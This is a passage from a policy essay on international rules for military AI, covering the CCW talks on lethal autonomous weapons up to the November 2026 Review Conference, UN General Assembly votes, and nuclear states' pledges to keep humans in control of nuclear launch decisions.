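A norm is harder to reverse when a government must first procure the weapons. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, so a government that changes its mind may have to build up a new stock. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start production. Building a stock takes time, during which the threat may fade or voters may object. A ban on autonomous weapons would be easier to reverse if armies kept drones that needed only a software update to attack without approval, and harder if they had never bought the sensors for finding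 people or trained troops to use such weapons.

National law can also restrain people when foreign governments don't react. The Mine Ban Treaty requires its members to punish violations, so an officer who lays banned mines may be prosecuted at home. The United States did not join the treaty, but its own moratorium on mine exports lasted for decades.

Finally, a rule gives other governments grounds for protest. A German submarine sank the passenger liner Lusitania in May 1915, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests over this and another sinking, Germany ordered its crews not to sink passenger ships without warning, and attacks on merchant ships fell for the rest of the year. Germany had a strong reason to listen because it wanted to keep the United States out of the war. Protest achieves less without such leverage. JURIST reports that 47 countries condemned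 Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster-munition treaty, but Lithuania did not rejoin.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The toll might well have been higher if armies had kept the 55 million mines they destroyed.

### Before the first success, or after it

A ban is easier to accept before armed forces depend on a weapon, because no units have trained with it, no officers have built careers on it, and no company has a contract to lose. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will create all three of these interests at once.

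However, a weapon that barely exists is harder to define. The delegates of 1899 banned gas shells but overlooked canisters. In 1868, European governments had banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams because they caused terrible wounds. Armies now routinely break the letter of that rule by using small explosive rounds against equipment, but they generally avoid bullets meant to explode inside a person. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans last longer when they describe a weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does, and leave out technical details.

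Rules based on purpose are harder to verify, because inspectors can weigh a shell but can't see what its designer intended. A limit on the size of armed drones would be easy to check but might soon be out of date. A ban on drones intended to hunt people would stay relevant for longer, but a government could claim that its drones were meant to target vehicles.

Governments may also refuse an early ban because the weapon might prove decisive. Scharre and Lamberth think hype about AI adds to this reluctance. The hype would fade with time if the weapons disappointed, but if they performed well, governments would resist a ban more strongly.

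The effect of waiting depends on how well a weapon works when it is first used. Governments accepted a ban on gas, which mostly held, after gas proved horrible but did not win the First World War. Most naval powers refused to give up submarines, which were also horrible, because they worked. If military AI follows the same pattern, a visible success will make a ban harder to get, while a serious failure could make one easier. The Minab strike might have been such a failure, but it has not led to a ban, perhaps because Maven had also helped to hit a thousand targets that day.

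It is too late to ban decision-support systems in advance. Autonomous drones have already killed people in Ukraine, but most armies don't yet depend on them, so governments can still act early and with some knowledge of the weapon. For instance, they could allow a drone to follow a vehicle that its pilot has marked but forbid it to search an area for people. Governments would learn least by waiting to ban automated nuclear launch, because they can't try out automatic retaliation in a small war first.

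## The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they could have started negotiating a binding treaty, but they agreed instead to draft an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

### One objection is enough

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts very little by itself. States attach protocols to it on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and a state can join some protocols and stay out of others. The newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

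The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal and even stop the others from discussing it formally. In 2023 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for a three-day meeting. According to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, delegates lost more than a day as a result and had to work informally, without observers.

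Consensus favors governments that want no new rules, because they lose little if the talks collapse, while governments that want rules lose years of work. But failure also carries a risk for opponents such as Russia. If the CCW produced nothing, other states might write a treaty somewhere Russia has no veto. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the CCW was the best forum for the subject and that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In October, Belgium hinted that states might go elsewhere when it warned that failure to agree on treaty negotiations would weaken confidence in the convention.

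A benefit of consensus is that any text the CCW adopts has the consent of members that build these weapons, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. None of these four states has joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

### How the talks reached a shared text

The first meetings were informal. In 2016, members decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group, too, adopts its reports by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By 2019 it had agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying it to machines (Lieber Institute, *Human Responsibility Retained*). The principles did not define the weapons or set a minimum level of human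 control.

In 2023 members gave the group a more specific task, to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on a draft that he revised after each round. At the start of the March 2026 session, over 40 states were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the draft. By the end of the week, over 70 were, including a group of African states, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

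The war with Iran had just begun, and the heavy use of military AI in it may have made governments without such weapons more eager for limits. But the timing is weak evidence of this, since campaigners had already been gathering support for months.

The experts adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day.

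### Which weapons the text describes

Paragraph 25 of the text describes the weapons it covers. In an earlier draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS (2025) characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counted if an operator had set the target's parameters.

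Before the group adopted the final version, In den Bosch read out how members should understand the paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. Whether a system fits the definition depends on what it can do. Some delegations had proposed defining the weapons by their purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt those proposals.

This choice closes a loophole. If purpose decided the matter, the maker of the Altius drone, which can reportedly complete a mission alone, could say it designed the drone to be used with human approval. Under a capability test, the drone probably counts even with the approval step switched on, so an inspector would have to prove the capability but not how the software was set during an attack.

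In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified. If they give the weapon only a category and it decides which objects belong, the weapon still falls under the description. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction, and leaves the same gap if a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

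Late changes also affected the word "lethal". Israel welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" to a revised draft, according to the United Nations record of the debate. In den Bosch gave a broader final explanation, saying that the description includes any system with the listed capability when someone uses it. Lawyers could still argue about whether the description covers a gun that shoots down only mortar rounds.

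### What it would prohibit and regulate

The drafts followed an approach that many governments favour, banning autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulating the rest. The ICRC (2026) supported the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft and singled out paragraph 32, which restricted use. In den Bosch described the adopted version as affirming that humanitarian law applies, together with related prohibitions and regulations.

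Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that soldiers cannot aim at a military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Turkey therefore put on record that the paragraphs that use "must", including 31, 32 and 34, only reflect existing obligations and bind each state only as far as it has accepted those obligations. Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the detailed rules on targeting.

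The largest omission is a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. Stop Killer Robots complained in August, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), that the expert group had not addressed it. Without that ban, an army could use an autonomous drone to attack soldiers if doing so complied with the general law.

Other paragraphs concern legal reviews, accountability and ways to reduce risk from development to use. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Campaigners had wanted more exact terms. In January, Acheson (2026) noted in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that wording on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. By the last session, a draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and Human Rights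 Watch (2026) asked delegates to keep that wording.

### "Control and human judgment"

The text requires "control and human judgment" so that attacks comply with the law. Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to put the word "human" before "control" as well. Without it, an engineer could call a software limit on a drone's search area "control", even if nobody was watching the drone.

The wording is a compromise with governments that reject any fixed standard. According to the Lieber Institute, a centre at West Point, the United States consistently opposed both "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Turkey accepted the adopted phrase on the understanding that it creates no new standard and does not require constant, direct control. Turkey also read paragraph 36 as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect itself, within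 mission parameters that a person had already authorised.

This brings the talks back to whether judgment exercised before an attack counts as control over it. The text requires judgment and specifies ways to exercise it, but a government that thinks carefully defining the search area is enough can still say it complies.

Human Rights Watch welcomed the late draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias. "Bias" can cover both skewed training data and automation bias, which is people's excessive reliance on a machine. A duty to reduce automation bias would be sensible but hard to apply, because few remedies have good evidence behind them. A government could run a training course and report that it had mitigated bias while changing very little about how its officers review targets.

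### What the experts gave up

Austria told the September preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. It did not identify the delegations or the paragraphs.

The adopted text may refer to a narrower body of law than an earlier draft did. Human Rights Watch had praised the draft for tying control to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), because this left room for human rights law. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted text referred to international law "applicable in armed conflict". If his summary follows the final wording, the text offers less protection against police use of such weapons in peacetime.

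The group also qualified its agreement by recommending that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Turkey called such qualifiers essential and said that the group's work should not become the basis of a legally binding instrument. Austria joined the same consensus but wanted the text to become the basis for negotiating one. Both could accept the text because it left their main disagreement unresolved.

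### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened on 16 November with several plans for what should come next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a slower timetable toward the same goal.

| Plan | Time allowed | Intended result |
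| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states, early October | 25 days of negotiation | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States, during the conference | Five more years | Optional guidelines |
| Adopted on 21 November | Two years, 2027 and 2028 | An instrument, binding or not |

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates talked informally to get round the veto. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had said the talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

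Countries outside the great powers were divided among themselves. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. China had said only that it wanted a mandate acceptable to all.

Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more precisely as states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. If all of them belong to the CCW, they make up just over three quarters of its members, 30 states short of the full membership. The CCW decides by consensus, so even a majority of that size can't adopt an instrument over another member's objection.

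In the last hours, several countries that wanted a treaty, including Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The final document gives the expert group a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument under humanitarian law and report back in 2028. It does not mention a legally binding instrument. The group will draft first and then recommend whether members should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

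Both sides compromised. The United States had asked for five years of talks aimed at guidelines, but accepted two years and the word "instrument", which could still mean a treaty. The majority gave up the word "protocol", which would have made clear that the goal was a treaty. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) quotes a diplomat who told AFP that military powers had imposed many obstacles to a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

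Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a foreign ministry statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that members had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for them.

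The Swiss verdict is fair if one compares the result with the previous decade, when the experts formulated elements of an instrument. Now they have to draft the instrument itself by a fixed date. The ICRC is right about the delay. If members adopt a protocol at the end of 2028, and it takes as long to enter into force as the blinding-laser protocol did, it will become law in late 2031. The Pentagon plans to have its Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027. Any member can again object to a binding text in 2028, so governments that prefer guidelines need only wait.

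### The arguments for and against new rules

Russia's main argument is that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, including ones that use AI. That is true, and even supporters of a treaty agree. Russia also sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions and thinks each state should decide how to exercise human control. But the law requires the people who plan an attack to verify their target, and an autonomous weapon selects its target after the planning is done. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute article, describes the ability to select targets without a human as the core of a weapon's autonomy. General rules don't specify how much a commander must verify before launching such a weapon, so armed forces can reach different answers. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches".

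Turkey's position also involves some tension. If the September text only repeats existing duties, making it binding should add little burden. Turkey could reply that a treaty might commit it to rules from the 1977 protocol, which it chose not to join, or that courts might later read more into the text than its drafters meant. Those are real drawbacks, but only if the rules would require something new.

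Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can greatly reduce harm to civilians, and this could be right. A drone that recognises a tank may hit fewer bystanders than an unguided shell, and banning a more accurate weapon would lead to more deaths. But nobody has published an independently checked comparison of autonomous weapons with pilots attacking similar targets. Even good evidence that the weapons reduce harm would support strict testing and limits on where armies use them more than it would support having no rules.

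The objection that key terms are undefined has weakened since the group agreed on a description of the weapons. Governments can no longer say that nobody knows what a treaty would cover, though In den Bosch called the description a "working characterization" and members can reopen it. The objection remains stronger for human control, which means different things to the ICRC, the Pentagon and academic critics. But negotiators usually define terms during negotiations, so the lack of definitions is a poor reason to refuse to start them.

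Supporters of a treaty worry first about accountability. A court can convict a commander who intends to kill civilians, but it is harder to convict one who launched a lawful weapon that targeted the wrong people for reasons nobody foresaw. Armed forces could close much of this gap without a treaty by making commanders answer for the systems they use, though they have less reason to do so when rivals don't.

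The ICRC's strongest argument is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. Users "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). This problem is more serious in some surroundings than in others. A drone that searches empty sea for warships for ten minutes is much less likely to surprise its user than one that searches a town for fighters. Unpredictability is therefore a better argument for limits on places, targets and time than for a complete ban.

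The same ICRC paper warns that the weapons are spreading quickly in an arms race. A treaty could slow exports and make companies reluctant to sell the technology, but armed groups can build cheap drones from commercial parts and would not take part in the negotiations. Russia or the United States might not join the treaty either. A government deciding whether to join would have to judge whether its own restraint is useful even if some enemies show none.

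### How much recent delegation the text would reach

The September text covers weapons, but most of the delegation described here happened before anyone fired a weapon. The table applies the chair's explanation to the main cases.

| Use | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maven in the Iran war | No | People approved the strikes |
| The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza | No | The software recommended targets and officers approved them |
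| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Mostly not | The pilot picks a particular target before the software takes over |
| Drone swarm near Bakhmut, 2024 | Yes | AI identified targets within an area |
| Russia's V2U drone | Yes, if Ukrainian intelligence is right | It can select and attack targets by itself |

The text does not cover most of what AI has done in recent wars, and it would not have applied to the strike on the Minab school. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help. The attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, where drones apparently chose their own targets, caused about five known deaths. There may be many more undocumented deaths from such attacks, but only a very large number would change the conclusion that the text leaves out most military uses of AI in these wars.

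The text would still block one important step, which is to connect targeting software directly to drones and remove the officer between them. The combination could identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so it would count as an autonomous weapon even if no single part of it did.

But the text would barely address an officer who stays in place and approves everything. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, find that a human was nominally in the loop in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, but incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermined oversight. A treaty on autonomous weapons could make such an officer more useful to an army, because 20 seconds of approval would keep the system outside the treaty. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by requiring that the intervention be a real decision, made with enough time and evidence. They would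 then be regulating decision support, which many of them have tried to keep out of these talks.

Policy on autonomous weapons has developed separately from wider discussions of military AI, and SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align them. One reason to keep them apart is that a treaty on drones is already hard to agree on, and including every army's targeting software would give more governments a reason to object.

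### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so votes there show opinion better than the talks in Geneva do, though the Assembly's resolutions on this subject aren't binding. According to Stop Killer Robots, 161 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2024, and 156 supported one in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to advance to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained.

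This majority is less united than it looks, because the resolution called for "an instrument", which a government can support while opposing a binding one. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, yet EU diplomats listed all four among the states that resisted binding rules three weeks later. The campaign's count of 130 countries that have said they want a treaty is a better measure of support for one.

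Polls also show wide public support. Løvold cites a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents favoured an international treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, published the survey with the polling firm Dynata. Few people oppose controlling weapons in general, so the result is weak evidence of what they would give up to get a treaty.

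A separate resolution covers military AI as a whole, including decision support. It passed the committee in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States had supported a similar text the year before but now voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation objected that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The resolution called only for efforts to address the risks and opportunities and for a three-day meeting in 2026.

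The American vote changed more than three months before the war with Iran, so the new administration's general hostility to international rules on AI explains the change better than battlefield success does. Success in Iran may have later made the position firmer.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Two other efforts cover the software that the CCW text leaves out, but neither creates legal duties. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and by November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, not including Russia or China. The declaration calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. It also asks states to train personnel to understand the limits of AI and reduce the risk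 of automation bias.

These commitments, if armies followed them, would do more about hurried approvals in a targeting cell than the September text would. But the declaration has no inspections or penalties, and each government decides how to apply it. The country that wrote the declaration ran the campaign in which the Minab strike happened.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023, when the United States and China both endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country signed the final declaration. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending supported the declaration, a list of 20 principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons,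 clear chains of command, and testing and training.

That trend is discouraging, since the pledges require so little. Great powers also declined to endorse a nonbinding document, which weakens the argument that they reject treaties only because treaties are binding. The summit took place three weeks before the attack on Iran, so the war cannot explain the result either.

### Getting round the veto

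CCW members can start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN secretary-general then asks all the others for their views. If a majority (at least 65 members) agrees, a negotiating conference has to meet. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 members that had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft.

In practice the margin is thinner. Some of those governments made their statements expecting talks by consensus, and may not want to force a conference on the United States. The experts also weakened the draft after August, which could make it less attractive to its strongest supporters. And Article 8 requires members to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which was adopted by consensus in 1980. Even if a majority opened the conference, opponents who attended could therefore claim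 a veto over its result.

Supporters could also go to the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in negotiations that required consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The 163 votes of October 2026 suggest that a similar move on autonomous weapons could pass, although some of the states that cast them would probably not support a binding text.

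The last option is for willing governments to write a treaty by themselves, as they did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It could be much stronger than anything the CCW is likely to adopt: it could ban weapons that attack people, set a clear standard for human control, and cover software that nominates individuals as targets. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and so might Ukraine and other states on Russia's border, which have the most immediate use for the weapons.

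Such a treaty would restrain its members' armies, their arms companies and perhaps their banks. It might also affect non-members that depend on members for components or bases. It would have the least effect on a war between two states that had refused to join. A weak CCW text would cover those states but require little of them, so supporters have to decide how long to keep seeking those states' agreement. The end of 2028 is a natural time to decide, because under the new mandate they will know by then whether the experts' instrument is a treaty or a set of guidelines.

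## What nuclear states have promised about human control

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and seven of them have publicly supported keeping people in control of them. In January 2021, a U.S. commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The statements made since then differ in wording, and some allow software a much larger role than others.

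### The pledges, word by word

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (July 2026) collects the official wording. The table's last column gives a plain reading of each phrase.

| Statement | Key words | What they cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Critical warning and advice, and carrying out the order |
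| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons, without naming nuclear ones |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps including those on alert levels and targets |
| United States, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning and advice, and carrying out the order |
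| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Everything nuclear, in vague terms |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution of 2024 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision, under a stricter standard |

A president who chooses from options prepared by software still satisfies the Biden-Xi statement, because a person makes the decision. The 2022 paper, which the three governments submitted to a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also requires "human control and involvement" in warning and advice, at least where they are critical to the decision.

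But nobody has fully settled which actions are critical, as the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out. A satellite's first detection of a launch informs the decision, and software already does much of the detecting. Either detection is critical and a person has to take part in it, or the word "informing" in the pledge covers less than it seems to.

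The American wording has also changed slightly. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report to the 2026 treaty review omits those four words. One officer reading a finished assessment might satisfy the newer version, whereas the older one required people to take part in every critical action. The change may be only editorial. Both versions refer to decisions to start or end nuclear use, so it is unclear whether they cover the choice of further strikes in between, when delegation would be most tempting.

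Russia's report to the same review adds that its approach is an "immutable constant" and that the country's top leaders exercise strict oversight. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, might meet that description, since leaders had to activate it and an officer had to launch. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's missile forces, was less absolute in December 2024. Su and colleagues translate him as saying that replacing people in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because Russia had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing even for routine work. That reason would weaken if AI did well elsewhere, so success in war could undermine Karakaev's statement more easily than the others.

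China's white paper calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for control that prevents "unauthorized actions". A leader could authorise an automatic response in advance, accept responsibility for it and claim to comply with both requirements. The Biden-Xi statement is more specific, but it affirms only a "need" for human control, and Biden left office two months later.

Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it, but has not quite made a promise about its own forces. It did endorse the 2024 Seoul blueprint on military AI, which repeats the "informing and executing" language. France referred to the 2022 paper in its report to the 2026 review. Britain separately promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use.

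Israel and North Korea have made no such pledge. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise how it would use them. North Korea's silence is more worrying because its 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law may only mean that officers have standing orders to launch, but small nuclear states have the most to gain from automatic retaliation.

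### What American law adds

Congress has put part of the American pledge into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. "Positive" presumably means that someone has to act, for example by turning a key. If so, an officer's ability to stop an automatic launch would not be enough. But this clause covers only the execution of an order, and "should not" is weaker than a prohibition.

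The ban on AI launch decisions in the Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would be stronger. According to Liang, members of both parties first sought such a ban in 2023. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which Congress still had to pass. The committee's announcement does not mention the ban, so it does not show whether the ban survived.

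The broadest American promise, which also covers the information a president receives, is the easiest to change because it appears only in policy documents. Congress has enacted or considered only the parts that cover the decision and its execution, which presidents already have good reason to control.

The next table applies three of the texts to hypothetical arrangements. The answers are judgments, since no court or inspector has interpreted any of this wording.

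| Arrangement | Allowed by the Biden-Xi statement? | Allowed by the 2022 paper? | Allowed by the Senate ban? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A computer launches missiles when its sensors report an attack | No | No | No |
| A computer detects an attack and gives a duty officer authority to launch | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
| Software reports an attack to the president and no officer checks the data | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
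| Software picks the targets after the president orders a strike | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
| Officers approve the software's assessment without reading it | Yes | Formally, yes | Yes |

All three texts rule out the first arrangement, which hardly anyone proposes, but none clearly rules out the last. An armed force could end up with that arrangement without deciding to adopt it.

### The vote on resolution 80/23

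On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt what Klare calls its first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to report on these policies voluntarily, as far as national security allows.

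This wording covers whole systems, including warning sensors and radio links as well as the launch decision. It sets a lower standard for the quality of human control, because a technician watching a screen might count as oversight.

None of the nine nuclear states voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea as voting against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

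Their reasons differed, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. That objection is weaker because they are not having that discussion. The three Western governments complained that the resolution ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China argued similarly. The complaint is fair, since the only specific benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover risks beyond command systems, and to recognise that nuclear states differ in how they manage these systems and what they disclose.

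Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan did not vote against or abstain on the broader resolution on military AI that the UN General Assembly adopted the same day.

A vote against the resolution isn't evidence of a plan to automate nuclear launch. RSIS suggests that the opponents didn't want even a nonbinding text to create expectations about their conduct. For Britain and France, this motive seems more likely than a change of mind about human control, because the resolution cites their existing policy with approval. It would have added pressure on them to explain how they carry out that policy.

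States without nuclear weapons have also resisted this kind of language. In 2023, the first draft of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI included the sentence from the 2022 paper. Su and colleagues report that it was dropped after officials from non-nuclear states questioned it. Some privately worried that promising human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

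RSIS values resolution 80/23 mainly for starting a regular discussion. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that rivalry and uneven commitments limit the resolution. The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session, but it is unclear whether members have voted on a successor.

### Do the pledges restrain anyone?

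The American pledge has at least lasted. The Trump administration repeated it in May 2026, after the first months of the war with Iran and while the Pentagon was removing limits on conventional military AI. Officials could easily have left the pledge out if success in that war had made them keener to automate nuclear decisions. But they gave up nothing by repeating it, and classified programmes may be developing differently.

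Leaders also have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, so the pledges need little enforcement in ordinary times. The pledges can still reassure a rival that would keep human control if others did, and they give legislators and officers something to cite against a bad proposal.

Leaders have much less reason to keep software out of warning and advice, where it seems to take no authority from them. The pledges are vaguest on these functions, so they may be least effective where governments most want to use AI.

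American nuclear forces already use AI for analysis. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Richard Correll, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, who told Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret large amounts of data. Correll linked this to the Pentagon's drive for an "AI-first" workforce, which began before the war, so his statement is poor evidence that nuclear forces adopted AI because it succeeded on the battlefield. The quoted passage doesn't specify whether the AI is used in nuclear warning or planning. The command can probably use AI this way without breaking the American pledge, as long as a person uses the results.

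Outsiders could not easily detect a violation of these promises. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear states had no agreed definitions and no active talks on putting human control into practice. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired earlier that year, and a review of a different treaty, to which both governments had sent their pledges, ended without an agreed outcome.

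Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that even a state that keeps its promise of human control could launch by mistake if people trust a false warning. Without a measurable limit on the risk of accidental launch, they write, these commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". That is too harsh if it means the pledges are useless, since a ban on automatic launch removes one path to disaster. But they are right that the pledges don't prevent a launch when a person accepts a false alarm.

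### Defining the words and listing what stays human

Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear states go through their command functions one by one and identify which uses of AI they find destabilising. The states also need to clarify basic terms. China and the United States could sign the same statement and mean different things by it, because Chinese usage of "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for technical systems, while the American definition also includes planning and decision-making.

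Governments could state, for each step in a nuclear decision that they have already described publicly, whether a person must perform it, check it or only be able to stop it. They could start this way without revealing secrets. India has described a political council that alone can authorise nuclear use and an executive council that advises it. Russia's published doctrine mentions receiving data on missile launches and judging how serious a conventional threat is. Such statements would settle many of the doubtful cases in the table above, though some governments may prefer the doubt because it leaves them free to change their systems.

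Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, goes further and would bar software from some functions. Software would not select targets for nuclear war plans or propose new targets during a war, and warning software would stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Command systems would also have "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use that a human has not approved.

Physical disconnection is the best of these ideas, because it doesn't depend on an officer staying alert. A state's own auditors could check the wiring, even if foreign inspectors could not. Disconnection would not protect a leader from believing a false alarm, which is why the rule on targeting matters too. But a complete ban on targeting software would stop staff from quickly estimating how many civilians each option would kill. A narrower rule could let software calculate the effects of options that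 people propose, but forbid it to propose options itself or rank any.

Su and colleagues would add weapons to the list, and suggest steps to keep nuclear warheads off uncrewed aircraft and submarines. Other states might notice a violation, since they can watch tests and bases. Russia would have to give up Poseidon, its nuclear underwater drone, and is unlikely to do so without something in return.

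### A limit on the chance of an accidental launch

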